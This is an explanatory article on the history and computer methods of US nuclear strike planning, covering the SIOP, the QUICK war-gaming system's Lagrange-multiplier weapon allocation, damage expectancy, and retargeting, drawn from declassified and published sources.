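# Computer-generated nuclear strike options and what-if wargaming: purposes, methods and risks

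## What is a nuclear strike plan, and what do computers do in it?

A nuclear strike plan is a prepared scheme for using nuclear weapons in a war. It matches weapons to targets, gives each missile and aircraft a route and a time, and groups the attacks into strike options, which are sets of targets, weapons and timings that a leader can order as a unit. The United States called its general plan the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) from 1961 to 2003, and has since replaced it with numbered operations plans. Such a plan can involve thousands of weapons, and one explosion can wreck another weapon on its way in, so military planners have long used computers for much of the calculation. They also use computers for what-if wargaming, which means simulating a nuclear exchange and rerunning the simulation with changed assumptions to see how the result changes.

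Supporters of these tools argue that faster and more flexible planning makes deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation) more credible. They also expect it to use weapons more efficiently and strengthen a government's negotiating position. Critics worry that leaders in a crisis will choose from options that computers have prepared, using assumptions the leaders may never have seen. Nearly all the public evidence is American, and outsiders can follow only the American plan in any detail.

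### Who makes the plan

During the 1950s the United States had no single nuclear strike plan. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the long-range bombers, and the commanders of American forces overseas kept separate target lists. Some targets were scheduled for two or three separate strikes (Clark, Giroux and White, 2004, *History of the United States Strategic Command*). The dispute between the services intensified over the Polaris submarine, which could launch nuclear missiles from under water. The Air Force wanted SAC to control it, and the Navy refused. In August 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a compromise under which the Navy kept its submarines and a new body, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff, would plan the use of all the services' strategic weapons together. SAC's commander directed the staff, while a Navy vice admiral oversaw its daily work.

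The staff's first plan, SIOP-62 (for fiscal year 1962), took effect on 1 April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes it from declassified records. A full strike, launched ahead of an expected Soviet attack, would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. If the Soviet Union struck first, the American forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities. Eisenhower said that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me" when he received his first report on it. The commandant of the Marine Corps complained that it treated communist countries alike, whether or not they had joined the war.

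After Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, sought alternatives to attacking cities, the planning staff built SIOP-63 out of five strike options, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, a collection of the staff's declassified histories. Later administrations pressed for limited options, which use a small part of the force against a restricted set of targets.

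The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff lasted until 1 June 1992, when the new United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM) absorbed its work. According to Clark and colleagues, the job of writing the SIOP passed almost unchanged to STRATCOM's plans and policy directorate. The Pentagon dropped the name "SIOP" in February 2003, and the first plan under the new title, OPLAN 8044 Revision 03, dates from 1 March that year, according to *U.S. Changes Name of Nuclear War Plan* (2004). Its replacement, STRATCOM's *CDRUSSTRATCOM OPLAN 8010-08*, was due to take effect on 1 February 2008 if the secretary of defense approved it. A further version, OPLAN 8010-12, was in force in 2013.

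### From a president's guidance to an order

The fullest public description of how the staff built a plan is *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. It covers the process at the end of the Cold War.

The president begins with a directive that sets broad aims. Ronald Reagan issued one in November 1981 that George H. W. Bush reaffirmed and that was still in force in 1991. It named broad categories of targets and required a range of attack options, a reserve of weapons, and communications that could survive an attack. The secretary of defense then turns the directive into a document of fewer than twenty pages that sets objectives, constraints and planning assumptions. The document also rules out some assumptions, such as perfect communications. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior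 military officer, then issues an annex of about 250 pages. It specifies how many options the planners must build, what each should accomplish, in what circumstances a president could use it, and how much damage is enough.

The planning staff then drew up a target list. They started from the Defense Intelligence Agency's inventory of potential targets and picked the installations that fitted the guidance. These fell into four categories: nuclear forces, military and political leadership, other military forces, and the industry and economy that would support a war. The last category included ammunition factories, railway yards, coal and electric power. The planners next chose aimpoints, the spots at which to direct the weapons, and used a computer model for part of this work. The model used each weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and each target's location and hardness, to find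 aimpoints where the smallest possible explosion would still do the required damage. Limits on harm to the surroundings could keep even an important installation out of a particular option.

The planners also had to assign weapons to aimpoints and coordinate the timing of the whole attack. Two warheads that arrive close together can destroy one another, a problem known as fratricide. Declassified histories published by the National Security Archive describe "strike timing sheets", which showed how every bomber and missile would reach its target without destroying the others. Planners could change a launch time or an aircraft's speed. They also compared the SIOP with NATO's nuclear plan to remove overlaps, but France did not commit its forces to NATO, and its plans were not part of this check.

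In the analysis phase, a second computer model estimated what each option would achieve. The usual measure was damage expectancy, the probability that a weapon arrives multiplied by the probability that it then does the required damage. The staff presented the results to the Joint Staff and the chairman, who approved the plan. Civilians in the Pentagon checked that it followed the guidance. An official told GAO that the president had been briefed on the SIOP in 1989 and again in 1990.

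A president therefore sees the plan late in the process, as a set of options with estimated results. By then, other people have decided which installations count as targets and how much damage is enough, and have used models to turn those decisions into numbers. Presidential guidance shapes this work, but only in broad terms, and people at each later stage add detail.

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) reports that, according to defense officials, the planning process had stayed virtually unchanged since 1991, even as the American stockpile fell from 19,008 weapons to 5,113 in 2009. The officials said that the structure of the plan and the number and categories of targets had changed. George W. Bush's 2002 directive had asked for a plan that would avoid an "all-or-nothing" response to a nuclear attack.

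A president's order to strike goes out as an Emergency Action Message. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, describes it as short, encrypted and written to a fixed format. It can be short because the targets, routes and timings are already in the plan. Bombers that had taken off on warning would wait at places chosen beforehand and go home if no message reached them. The Navy relied on relay aircraft trailing radio antennas several miles long to reach submerged submarines.

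### Slow planning and fast planning

GAO described deliberate planning, the slow peacetime work of building the full plan. It took about 18 months in 1991, and a new plan took effect every October. Staff made small corrections during the year. They held larger changes for the next edition because, officials told GAO, forcing them into the current plan could make it "unworkable".

Adaptive planning means building or changing a strike option quickly, in a crisis or during a war. STRATCOM began pursuing it in November 1992, within months of its founding, when it started an overhaul of its planning computers that lasted the rest of the decade. According to Clark and colleagues, the overhaul's aims included a shorter planning cycle and tools better suited to a crisis. Officials told GAO that by 2008 the secretary of defense's guidance explained why it was important to be able to develop new options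 rapidly.

Adaptive planning is faster than deliberate planning, but it leaves less time for review. The Joint Staff, the chairman and the civilians who wrote the guidance have months to review a deliberate plan and raise objections. Nobody can scrutinize an option built in a few hours as closely, so more depends on the software and on the rules planners put into it beforehand.

### Four jobs for a computer

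Computers do four different jobs around a strike plan, and the evidence on one of them does not carry over to the others.

One job of the computers is to generate plans. A plan generator assigns a stock of weapons to a list of targets according to a set of rules. The aimpoint model that GAO described did part of this. A generator's plans can be no better than the estimates it uses, which come from intelligence analysts, weapons laboratories and military commanders.

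Retargeting, or giving a weapon a new target, normally requires changing both the war plan and the data in the weapon system, but one can change without the other. In January 1994 the American and Russian presidents announced that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries from day to day. According to Clark and colleagues, American missiles would instead point at open ocean, but would stay on alert and could return to their SIOP targets within minutes. The step was so easy to reverse because it changed only the data in the missiles and left the war plan as it was. Carter mentions a much harder case, in which some strategists wanted to retarget whatever missiles survived a Soviet attack so that the most important targets stayed covered. That would have put a heavy load on communications at the worst possible time.

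Wargaming estimates what might happen in a war, without assigning weapons or changing any missile's target. For decades American planners wrote a hypothetical Russian strike plan against their own country, the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan, and used it to improve the American plan, according to Hans Kristensen, the researcher who reported the Red plan's cancellation. What-if questions are older than the SIOP. In November 1958 a subcommittee briefed Eisenhower on an imagined war in which the United States answered a surprise attack with strikes that included one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Burr writes that the scale evidently appalled him. The following year Eisenhower ordered a comparison of how two other kinds of retaliation would affect deterrence, one against military targets and one against a mix of military targets and cities.

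The last job is advising, or decision support, in which tools gather, rank or propose options and a person decides. A modest example is a table of damage estimates in a general's briefing. A language model, an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, propose actions and play roles, could do much more of the work. Advising overlaps with plan generation, since software that produces several plans and ranks one first is already giving advice. The output is advice because a person uses it to make a decision, and the risk depends on how closely that person checks it.

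### Warning and launching

Detecting an attack and firing a weapon are separate from these four jobs and belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn and inform leaders and carry their orders. Carter puts the flight time of a missile from a submarine near the American coast at about 10 minutes and that of a land-based missile at about 30. Sensors have to establish within that time whether an attack is real and how large it is. In the summer of 1980, a faulty component at the command post of the North American Aerospace Defense Command in Colorado began to produce false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. The signals changed erratically and did not look like a plausible attack, and everyone involved agreed that the country had come nowhere near war. The quality of the strike options would have made no difference to this failure of warning.

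Warning and planning are linked in one respect, because warning determines which options a leader can use. The SIOP always contained options for striking first if a Soviet attack was imminent. The National Security Archive explains in its documents from the Nixon years that these options depended on intelligence that could reveal such an attack before it began.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, was designed for the last step of the process, sending the launch order. If an attack had killed the leaders or cut them off, its rockets would broadcast the order to the surviving forces so that they could retaliate. It did not prepare options for leaders to choose from.

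### What outsiders can know

The SIOP's architects created a special category of secret for it, Extremely Sensitive Information. Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the plan itself, which one writer supposes is a stack of computer print-outs. GAO's auditors did not see it either. In 1991 they had no access to the policy documents that the planners used, and they acknowledged that this limited their ability to verify what officials told them. In 2012 the Defense Department withheld the main guidance documents and the war plan, and instead supplied briefings and information papers written for GAO's review. GAO checked these against interviews, mostly with officials from the same organisations. Its finding that the process had hardly changed is therefore the department's own account, which GAO had checked for consistency.

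Historians have better material on the early plans, though their access to it has been uneven. In 1981 the Navy opened the files of Admiral Arleigh Burke, who had fought the Air Force over the first SIOP. Two researchers, David Rosenberg and Fred Kaplan, copied what they could by hand, and the Navy closed the files again soon afterwards. Other records on the SIOP came out in 1996, but reviewers had removed even the fact that the plan was aimed at the Soviet Union and China. An appeal took eight years to restore that fact. The Pentagon also withheld objectives of the plan from one document after releasing them in another.

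Some of the best-known figures come from those handwritten notes. Kaplan reported that the whole SIOP-62 force would have delivered 7,847 megatons and killed an estimated 285 million people. When Burr wrote in 2004, no available document included either figure. He also warned that the planners' casualty estimates were too low, because they counted mainly blast and seriously underestimated the destruction from mass fires.

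Less information is available about the software. The 1991 fact sheet gives the purpose of two of the computer models and the quantities that mattered in them, but not the rules they used.

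## How does a computer match weapons to targets?

The Pentagon has released detailed manuals for one plan generator, the Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK), which generated nuclear war plans for both sides of an imagined war and then simulated them. *The NMCSSC Quick-Reacting General War Gaming System (QUICK)* (Hardiman, Sarassas et al., 1972) explains its methods to analysts who are not programmers. A Pentagon computing center and a contractor, the Lambda Corporation, produced the manual for the Joint Chiefs' Studies, Analysis and Gaming Agency. QUICK was built for wargaming, and the SIOP's own software may have followed different rules. But staff did use one of QUICK's features to develop the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan, the hypothetical Russian attack on the United States.

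### What the planner puts in

QUICK started from a database of both sides' forces and installations. The database listed the yield, accuracy, reliability, range and speed of the weapons, the aircraft and missiles that might intercept them, and the location, hardness and value of each target. Targets fell into classes such as missiles, bombers, command posts, airfields, nuclear storage sites, troops, and cities with their industry. For each run, a planner chose the forces and targets, the weapons to hold back, and the side that would strike first.

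The planner also had to specify how much each target mattered. The database already ranked the targets within a class, for example cities by population or industry. The planner then picked one typical target from each class and valued these against one another. In the manual's example, Moscow has 80 points in the database and Kiev 60, while two missile sites have 5 and 1. The planner sets Moscow at 16 and the larger missile site at 10. The program keeps the ratios within each class, applies the new ratio between the classes, and scales the total to 1,000, which gives Moscow 400 points, Kiev 300, and the missile sites 250 and 50. Hardiman and colleagues thought it easier to compare Moscow with one missile site than to decide what share of the total all cities should have.

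A target's value could also fall during the war, since a missile silo matters less to an attacker once its missile has launched. In the manual's example, a target loses 60 percent of its value after half an hour and another 20 percent after four hours. A bomber that arrived after six hours would earn credit for only about a fifth of the original value, so a missile might be the better choice. The planner's guess about when the enemy will launch therefore affects which weapons are assigned to which targets.

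QUICK took the targets and forces the planner supplied, without checking whether they were sensible, and searched for the assignment of weapons that would destroy the most target value on average.

### The chance that one weapon works

For every pairing of a weapon and a target, the program needs the probability that the weapon will destroy the target. This is its damage expectancy. Eden (2020), in *U.S. Planning for Pandemics and Large-Scale Nuclear War*, breaks the chance of arrival into three parts, which gives the full formula:

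damage expectancy = survival before launch × reliability of the weapon × penetration of defenses × probability of damage

The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, and on how well the target withstands the effects.

As an invented example, suppose a missile has a 0.9 chance of surviving until launch, a 0.85 chance of working properly, a 0.98 chance of getting through the defenses, and a 0.8 chance of doing the required damage if it arrives. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of success of about 0.6, so the missile would fail about four times in ten even though it is fairly likely to succeed at each stage.

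QUICK multiplied five probabilities. Four correspond to those in Eden's formula, and the fifth is the reliability of command and control, the chance that the launch order gets through. To estimate damage, QUICK took the radius within which a one-megaton explosion would destroy the target, scaled it to the weapon's yield, and allowed for the weapon's typical miss distance and the target's size. Some of the five probabilities were assumptions stored in the database. The program calculated others, such as a bomber's chance of penetration, which depended on its route.

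### Putting a price on a weapon

A weapon assigned to one target is not available for another, so the program cannot plan for each target separately. It also cannot try every combination, because ten different weapons and twenty targets already allow more than 10 trillion assignments, even if every weapon must be assigned to a target.

QUICK used the generalized Lagrange multiplier method, which Hugh Everett of the Institute for Defense Analyses had published in 1963. Hardiman and colleagues cited his paper as the source of their technique and reprinted part of it in an appendix. In this setting, a Lagrange multiplier is a threshold for using a weapon, measured in the same units as target value. The program sets a trial threshold for each group of similar weapons, then goes through the targets one at a time and assigns a weapon only where the expected value it adds exceeds its threshold.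 The program raises the threshold if this uses more weapons than the stock contains and lowers it if weapons are left over.

A small invented example shows how this works. Target A is worth 10, target B is worth 6 and target C is worth 3. Each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target, whatever happens to the others. The first weapon on A adds an expected 6. A second weapon on A matters only if the first one fails, which happens four times in ten, so it adds 0.4 × 6, or 2.4. The same calculation gives the value that each further weapon adds:

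| Target | First weapon | Second weapon | Third weapon | Fourth weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worth 10) | 6.00 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| B (worth 6) | 3.60 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| C (worth 3) | 1.80 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

With four weapons, the best plan uses the four largest numbers in the table. Two weapons go to A, one to B and one to C, and they destroy an expected 13.8 of the 19 points. Assigning a weapon only where its number is above a cutoff of 1.6 produces the same plan, because exactly four numbers are above 1.6. With a cutoff of 2, C gets no weapon and the plan uses three. With a cutoff of 1, B gets a second weapon and the plan uses five.

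Everett's proof that this works is short. Write H(x) for the value that an assignment x destroys, C(x) for the number of weapons it uses, and λ for the penalty per weapon. The program finds the assignment x\* that makes H(x) − λC(x) as large as possible. Suppose that another assignment destroyed more value than x\* without using more weapons. It would then have a larger H(x) − λC(x), which contradicts the choice of x\*. So x\* destroys as much value as possible with the number of weapons it uses. The argument extends to several types of weapon, with a penalty for each. Textbooks usually presented Lagrange multipliers as a tool for smooth functions, and Everett showed that they also work without smooth curves or fractions of a weapon.

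The method does not always find a plan that fits the exact stock available. If two targets are identical and there is only one weapon, it will assign a weapon to both or to neither, whatever minimum benefit it requires for using one. QUICK dealt with this by adding a small bonus for weapons it was using too little and a small penalty for those it was using too much. It strengthened both near the end of the calculation until the plan fitted the stock. The program could also calculate how far the plan might fall short of the best possible one.

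Everett pointed out that analysts rarely want the answer for only one stock of weapons. By trying a range of prices, they can answer what-if questions about how much a larger or smaller force would destroy.

### Shortcuts for a 1972 computer

QUICK had to simplify the problem before solving it. It grouped weapons of the same type and alert status if their bases were close together, and treated the weapons in each group as identical. It treated missile silos in the same squadron as identical targets. It also merged up to 40 neighboring installations into a single target if a one-megaton explosion on one of them could damage the next.

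The program then shuffled the target list. Similar targets sat next to each other in the database, and a long run of cities or airfields would have distorted its estimate of how fast the plan was using each kind of weapon. With the targets in random order, the program could detect a wrong price after a small sample and correct it before reaching the end of the list. It changed a price only when three separate estimates showed an error in the same direction.

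Even a single target had too many possible weapon combinations to test, so QUICK added one weapon at a time. It favored weapons that destroyed the most target value relative to their own assigned value, and removed any that were no longer worthwhile once others had been added. It then removed each remaining weapon in turn to see whether a different one would do better in its place.

Adding weapons one at a time fails when the first few achieve almost nothing. This can happen at a target with missile interceptors, where few weapons get through until the interceptors run out. For these targets, QUICK planned one attack that relied on a few weapons leaking past the defense and another that sent enough missiles to exhaust the interceptors and then added more. It kept whichever had the larger surplus of value over price.

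### What happens when guidance sets the damage

So far the only aim has been to destroy as much value as possible, but American guidance also specifies how much damage is enough for particular kinds of target. In Eden's example, a class of massive industrial structures must suffer severe damage with 90 percent probability. Planners would then expect to damage at least 90 out of every 100 so badly that they would need complete rebuilding.

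Under a rule like this, each target in the invented example would need three weapons to meet a requirement of 0.9, because two weapons destroy a target with probability 0.84 and three with probability 0.936.

| Rule | Weapons on A | Weapons on B | Weapons on C | Total weapons | Expected value destroyed, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the most value with four weapons | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 13.80 |
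| Reach 0.9 on A with four weapons | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 12.96 |
| Reach 0.8 on every target | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 15.96 |
| Reach 0.9 on every target | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 17.78 |

A damage requirement of 0.9 on A takes the only weapon away from C and lowers the total. Raising the requirement on all three targets from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the force from six weapons to nine. The three extra weapons together add 1.8 points, about as much as the first weapon on C adds alone. The rows use the same weapons and method of calculation and differ only in the guidance. The outcome of a dispute about how many warheads a country needs, including one in treaty talks, can therefore depend on the damage requirement.

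QUICK let the planner set a minimum and a maximum level of damage for any target. To reach a minimum, the program temporarily raised the target's value until another weapon was worth its price. At a price of 2, for instance, A's value would have to rise from 10 to about 21 to justify a third weapon. The requirement therefore has about the same effect as doubling the value the planner gave A. The program stopped raising the value if the total price of the weapons was too high relative to the target, or if it would have had to multiply the value by 100. If it could not reach the minimum, it reported that the requirement was too high.

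People also interpret the guidance before any of it reaches a computer. According to Eden, the staff in Omaha wrote their own translation of their instructions, known as the "Blue Book", and for many years higher officials did not know it existed. Broader target categories also give planners more choice. An officer joked to Eden in 1989 that planners told to destroy the Soviet ability to hit ping pong balls would have to attack the paddle factories if there were only one or two, whereas planners told to attack toy production could choose among many factories.

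### From an assignment to a flight plan

An assignment shows only how many weapons from each group should go to each target. In a later stage, QUICK worked out which aircraft or missile should carry them and whether the trip was possible.

A missile with one warhead is simple to assign, because its launch site and target largely determine its flight. A missile with several independently aimed warheads can spread them over only a limited area, called its footprint. The allocation stage ignored that limit, so it could produce assignments that no missile could carry out. To leave room for corrections, QUICK added fictitious weapons to its calculations and reduced their assumed chance of survival to compensate. By default, it added two extra missile loads plus 10 percent for these missiles. It removed the extras after determining which warheads could travel on the same missile.

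Bomber flights were harder to plan. A planner could define up to 30 corridors through which each side's bombers would enter enemy territory, along with exit routes and landing bases. QUICK divided the targets among the aircraft and scored each flight by multiplying the value of each target by the bomber's chance of surviving to reach it, then adding up the results. A safe landing counted for half the combined value of the flight's targets.

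The program then tried to improve the score. It could drop a target, change the order of targets, or replace a bomb with an air-to-surface missile so the bomber could stay away from a target's defenses. Flying low reduced the risk from defenses but used more fuel, so a long detour to one target could leave less fuel for flying low and make the bomber more vulnerable on the way to the others. The program could drop a target at this stage even if it had seemed worth attacking in the allocation stage.

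In a retaliatory plan, every weapon launched as soon as it could. In a first strike, the planner coordinated the launch times to give the enemy less warning, for example by having all the missiles on alert land at the same moment.

QUICK could run automatically from start to finish, but staff usually stopped it after each main stage to inspect the output. They could print the plan, change the objectives and run it again. They could also assign particular weapons to particular targets by hand, or set the minute a missile would arrive, and the program would allocate the rest.

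The rules were harder to inspect than the results. A companion volume for programmers with the same title, by Hardiman, Mapily and colleagues (1972), devotes about 300 pages to the code of the allocation program alone. An officer who found a strange assignment in a printed plan could correct it without knowing what caused it.

### Simulating the plans

The plan generator produced a plan for one side at a time. To play a complete war, staff ran it once for Red and once for Blue from the same database, then gave both plans to the simulator. They also set each side's start time and the state of its defenses. The simulator worked through the scheduled flights and launches and recorded what happened to them. At the end it listed where weapons had exploded, and separate programs calculated the damage.

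The probabilities in the simulation could differ from those in the plan. A planner could build an attack on the assumption that bombers would usually get through, then simulate it with much stronger air defenses to see how badly the plan did when that assumption was wrong. But both sides' plans were complete before the simulation began, so it could not represent an opponent who rethought the whole attack halfway through.

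Eden describes a similar cycle in actual American planning. Planners test their options with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an attack many times with random successes and failures. If the goal is to destroy 90 out of 100 targets and the average result is 70, they may use different warheads, add more warheads or move the aimpoints. Separate programs sometimes handled the planning and the simulation. CCTC (1978), a later edition of the QUICK manual, describes a system that wrote plans and prepared tapes for external simulators.

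### What the score means

The 13.8 points in the example have meaning only relative to the values the planner chose, and do not count buildings, soldiers or lives. If the planner had valued C at 2 points instead of 3, the fourth weapon would have gone to B, and C would have received none. The calculation is exact with either value, but it cannot show which value is right.

Some values are especially difficult to set because they depend on the rest of the plan. For example, destroying an air defense radar is useful mainly because bombers can then reach other targets. Ideally the program would calculate the radar's value from that effect, but Hardiman and colleagues considered this beyond the state of the art in 1972, so the planner had to assign the radar a value or a required level of damage directly.

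### When weapons fail together

The example also assumed that weapons fail independently of one another. Hardiman and colleagues regarded this as a serious error in simpler models, and argued that bad luck with individual weapons accounts for only a very small part of the uncertainty in a real plan. If a type of missile is less accurate in war than in tests, all missiles of that type will do worse than planned. If enemy air defenses are stronger than expected, every bomber is in more danger.

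Suppose the planner does not know whether every weapon has a 0.4 probability of success or every weapon has a 0.8 probability, and considers the two equally likely. The average is still 0.6, but two weapons on the same target now destroy it with probability 0.80, instead of the 0.84 calculated earlier. Three weapons reach only 0.888, below the required 0.9. Each target therefore needs a fourth weapon, and the plan for all three targets grows from nine weapons to twelve.

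Another remedy is cross-targeting, or sending different types of weapon against the same target so that one hidden fault cannot defeat the whole attack. QUICK encouraged this by letting the planner set how much of each risk was shared among weapons of the same type, class, region or alert status. In the manual's sample settings, 65 percent of the risk of mechanical failure is independent between weapons, compared with only 30 percent of the risk of destruction before launch. The settings treat the risk that a weapon arrives but fails to destroy its target as completely independent, so they ignore any shared error in the estimates of yield or accuracy.

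These settings were still guesses. The justification in the manual was that the assignments did not seem very sensitive to the details. Planners could also leave out shared failures when they applied the damage requirements, although QUICK's designers knew this made the calculation less realistic. QUICK offered the option because the programs that would later evaluate its plans ignored such failures, and staff wanted to be able to compare the results.

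### Fire and people

A nuclear explosion causes fires as well as a blast. QUICK classified targets by hardness, the blast pressure they could withstand in pounds per square inch, and its formula for the probability of damage had no term for fire. Burr criticized the casualty estimates for the first SIOP for a similar omission.

Leaving out fire lowers the estimated casualties, but it can also make a plan larger, because planners need more weapons to reach the required damage when each one seems less destructive than it is. If counting fire raised each weapon's chance of destroying its target from 0.6 to 0.7, two weapons per target would give a 0.91 chance of destroying it. The plan that required 0.9 on all three targets would then need six weapons instead of nine. The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, and fire would not matter equally for every target, since a city burns much more readily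 than an underground missile silo.

The official definitions of damage can have the same effect. Eden reports that some critics consider them grossly understated. In her example, "moderate" damage to a reinforced concrete building leaves the outside walls cracked, the inside walls badly cracked or blown down, and the frame permanently bent. If a plan requires severe damage, leaving a building in that condition does not count as success, even though few people could use it.

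Eden found that planners leave civilian deaths out of the targeting formulae because civilians are, in their phrase, "not objective to" the plan. Planners know that many civilians would die, and they can hold back attacks on some urban areas. But an optimization program can only account for what people include in its score or constraints. If two assignments destroy the same targets but one kills a million more people, a program that scores only target damage will give both the same score.

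### Rebuilding a war plan from public data

For most of the Cold War, outsiders could criticize this kind of planning but had no way to repeat it. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, tried to repeat it with a simulation. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) describes the simulation, which ran on personal computers with commercial mapping software. The team built its own database of Russian targets from satellite images, maps, arms control declarations and declassified American documents. The team also added census and weather data and the American government's published data on the effects of nuclear weapons.

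The team simulated two attacks with American weapons of the time. The first sent about 1,300 warheads against Russia's nuclear forces, including missile silos, mobile missile bases, submarine and bomber bases, storage sites, weapons factories and communications. It destroyed most of Russia's nuclear capability and caused 11 to 17 million casualties, including 8 to 12 million deaths. The second targeted cities with either 150 warheads from land-based missiles or 192 from submarines. It caused more than 50 million casualties with less than 3 percent of the American strategic arsenal.

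The attack on cities used a small fraction of the warheads but harmed at least three times as many people. So the number of people a plan harms depends far more on its targets than on its number of weapons. The results also weaken the claim that a country can spare civilians by attacking only military forces. Many of the warheads in the attack on military forces exploded at ground level, and most of the harm that McKinzie and colleagues emphasize came from the fallout.

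The NRDC had no access to the SIOP, so its simulation cannot confirm what the real plan contained. It was also arguing for a smaller arsenal and chose its scenarios with that debate in mind. Its main conclusion about civilians does not depend on matching the secret plan exactly, though, because any large attack with ground bursts on the same bases would produce fallout. Wind direction would not change damage expectancy, but it did affect the number of casualties, as did wind speed, how close the bases were to cities, and whether people had shelter. McKinzie and colleagues concluded that a war planner could not control these effects.

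## How fast can a strike plan be changed?

How fast a government can change a nuclear strike plan depends on how long planners need to work out the new plan and how long crews then need to prepare their weapons to carry it out. Toward the end of the Cold War, the complete SIOP took about 18 months to build, but crews could switch some missiles between prepared targets almost at once.

### Getting new targets into the weapons

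A ballistic missile needs data on where it starts, where its target is, and how it performs in flight. *Dynamic Retargeting for U.S. Strategic Forces* (Jackson, 1982) describes how American crews supplied these data. Jackson wrote the study at the RAND Corporation, which does research for the Pentagon, because planners were considering more strike options than the missiles could store.

A missile in a silo always starts from the same place, so its crew can load its targets long in advance. Each missile could hold a small number of targets, and switching between them, which engineers called reprogramming, took only a command. Retargeting, which meant assigning a target that was not in the missile's memory, was harder because someone first had to calculate and load the data for it.

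Crews could send new data to the Minuteman III remotely from the launch control center, where they controlled a group of missiles. For the older Minuteman II, somebody had to enter the silo with special tapes. Jackson doubted that anyone could do this soon after an attack, so each surviving missile would probably be limited to the eight targets it already held. Launch control centers sent the data for a new SIOP to the missiles by radio or cable about 14 days before it took effect. The missiles kept their old targets until one center in each squadron sent a message to switch, so the whole force could change plans together.

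A submarine moves, so nobody can finish the calculations for its missiles in advance. Its fire control computer loads the data during launch preparations, using the submarine's position at the time. Submarines armed with Poseidon missiles carried calculations for overlapping circles of ocean along their route. One computer held the data for the current circle while the crew loaded a second computer for the next. Targets could differ between circles, and a change that planners had prepared took effect instantly, but an unscheduled change took longer. On the newer Trident submarines, that delay was negligible if the target was within range and on one of the cassettes aboard.

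Bomber crews needed flight plans, navigation checkpoints, instructions for jamming radar, and simulated radar pictures of their targets. The material for one wing of B-52s filled a couple of filing cabinets. For strikes outside the SIOP, planners divided each crew's folder into two parts. They could prepare the long route to enemy territory and back in advance, but could plan the final approach only once they knew the target.

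Some of these bottlenecks had little to do with computing. Most bomber wings held detailed charts only of their own assigned targets, so they could not easily take over another wing's. Air-launched cruise missiles navigated using digital terrain maps and were "essentially useless" without the right ones. Jackson recommended solving both problems by distributing all the charts and maps beforehand.

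The weapon must also be able to use the new data. U.S. Strategic Command (1994) set a limit on field aborts in a requirements document for its planning computers. A field abort occurs when a weapon's fire control system rejects planning data it cannot carry out. The planning system's output had to work with the missile crews' existing software and a planned replacement called REACT. The system also had to exchange data with a Submarine Retargeting System, preferably through an electronic link, though tape was acceptable. Crews needed to receive changes early enough to update their missiles.

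### Why the full plan took 18 months

According to U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the planning staff had to complete each step, or nearly complete it, before the next could begin. A faster computer at one step could therefore save time only on that step. STRATCOM expected about 140 people to use the planning system: 30 on targeting, 50 on weapon assignment, 50 on analysis and 9 on quality review. It estimated that about 55 would be using it at the busiest times.

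The staff also did more by hand than the automatic runs of QUICK might suggest. Walker (1983), an Air Force colonel who had served on the planning staff in Omaha, writes in *Strategic Target Planning* that its analysts worked in a "manual, computer-assisted mode". They decided themselves which weapon to pair with which target, and used the computer mainly to manage information. By 1974 they had to consider more than 25,000 installations, and the number was growing by about 10 percent a year later in the decade.

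Walker opposed replacing the analysts with a "black box" that made these decisions. He argued that analysts could inspect the target list and aimpoints as the plan took shape and catch errors before later steps depended on them. He also argued that somebody had to decide which new information to include, since the staff had to consider several editions of the plan at once. They kept most new data out of the edition in force, admitted more to the one they were preparing, and did not need to filter data for the one after that.

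The filtering protected the forces in the field. The Minuteman III could change targets quickly, but the other weapons were slower, and retargeting one weapon could disrupt the plans for others that could not change. According to Jackson, bomber and missile attacks depended on one another for timing and for destroying air defenses, so changing one flight might force changes to several more.

Some of the slowness was therefore deliberate. Walker's objection that many of the decisions required military judgment would still apply with faster software. But there would be less need for a stable plan if every weapon could change targets as quickly as the Minuteman III.

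### Small options need more checking

By 1983, successive administrations had been asking for smaller and more varied strike options for almost a decade. Walker feared that they did not understand the technical limits. He argued that targeting theory had come to involve more than planners could carry out.

His main concern was that planners estimated the result of an attack from the average performance of each weapon. This works well when there are many weapons. Suppose that each of 100 targets has a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, independently of the rest. The expected number destroyed is 90, and the actual number will usually fall between 84 and 96. With only two targets, the expected number is 1.8, but there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will survive. If one did, a leader who had ordered the strike to send a carefully limited signal would have sent a different signal from the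 one intended.

Walker's historical example was the atomic bombing of Japan. The attack on Hiroshima went almost exactly to plan. Three days later, the crew of the second aircraft lost time waiting for an observation plane that never arrived, then made three runs over their primary target, Kokura, but couldn't see it. They no longer had the fuel to reach Niigata, so they flew to Nagasaki, the lowest priority on the list, and approached it mostly by radar. Records disagree on whether the bomb fell several thousand feet or more than a mile and a half from its aimpoint. The crew could change targets in flight because Nagasaki was already on their list, but the resulting attack was not the one planners had intended.

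A small option can take a surprising amount of work. Walker thought planners should calculate each weapon's effects more thoroughly when a strike used few weapons, especially if the aim was to spare civilians. They also needed to know how installations depended on one another, since disrupting part of a system might achieve as much as destroying all of it. Monte Carlo simulation could show the range of possible results, but in 1983 fully simulating a large attack took too much computer time to be practical.

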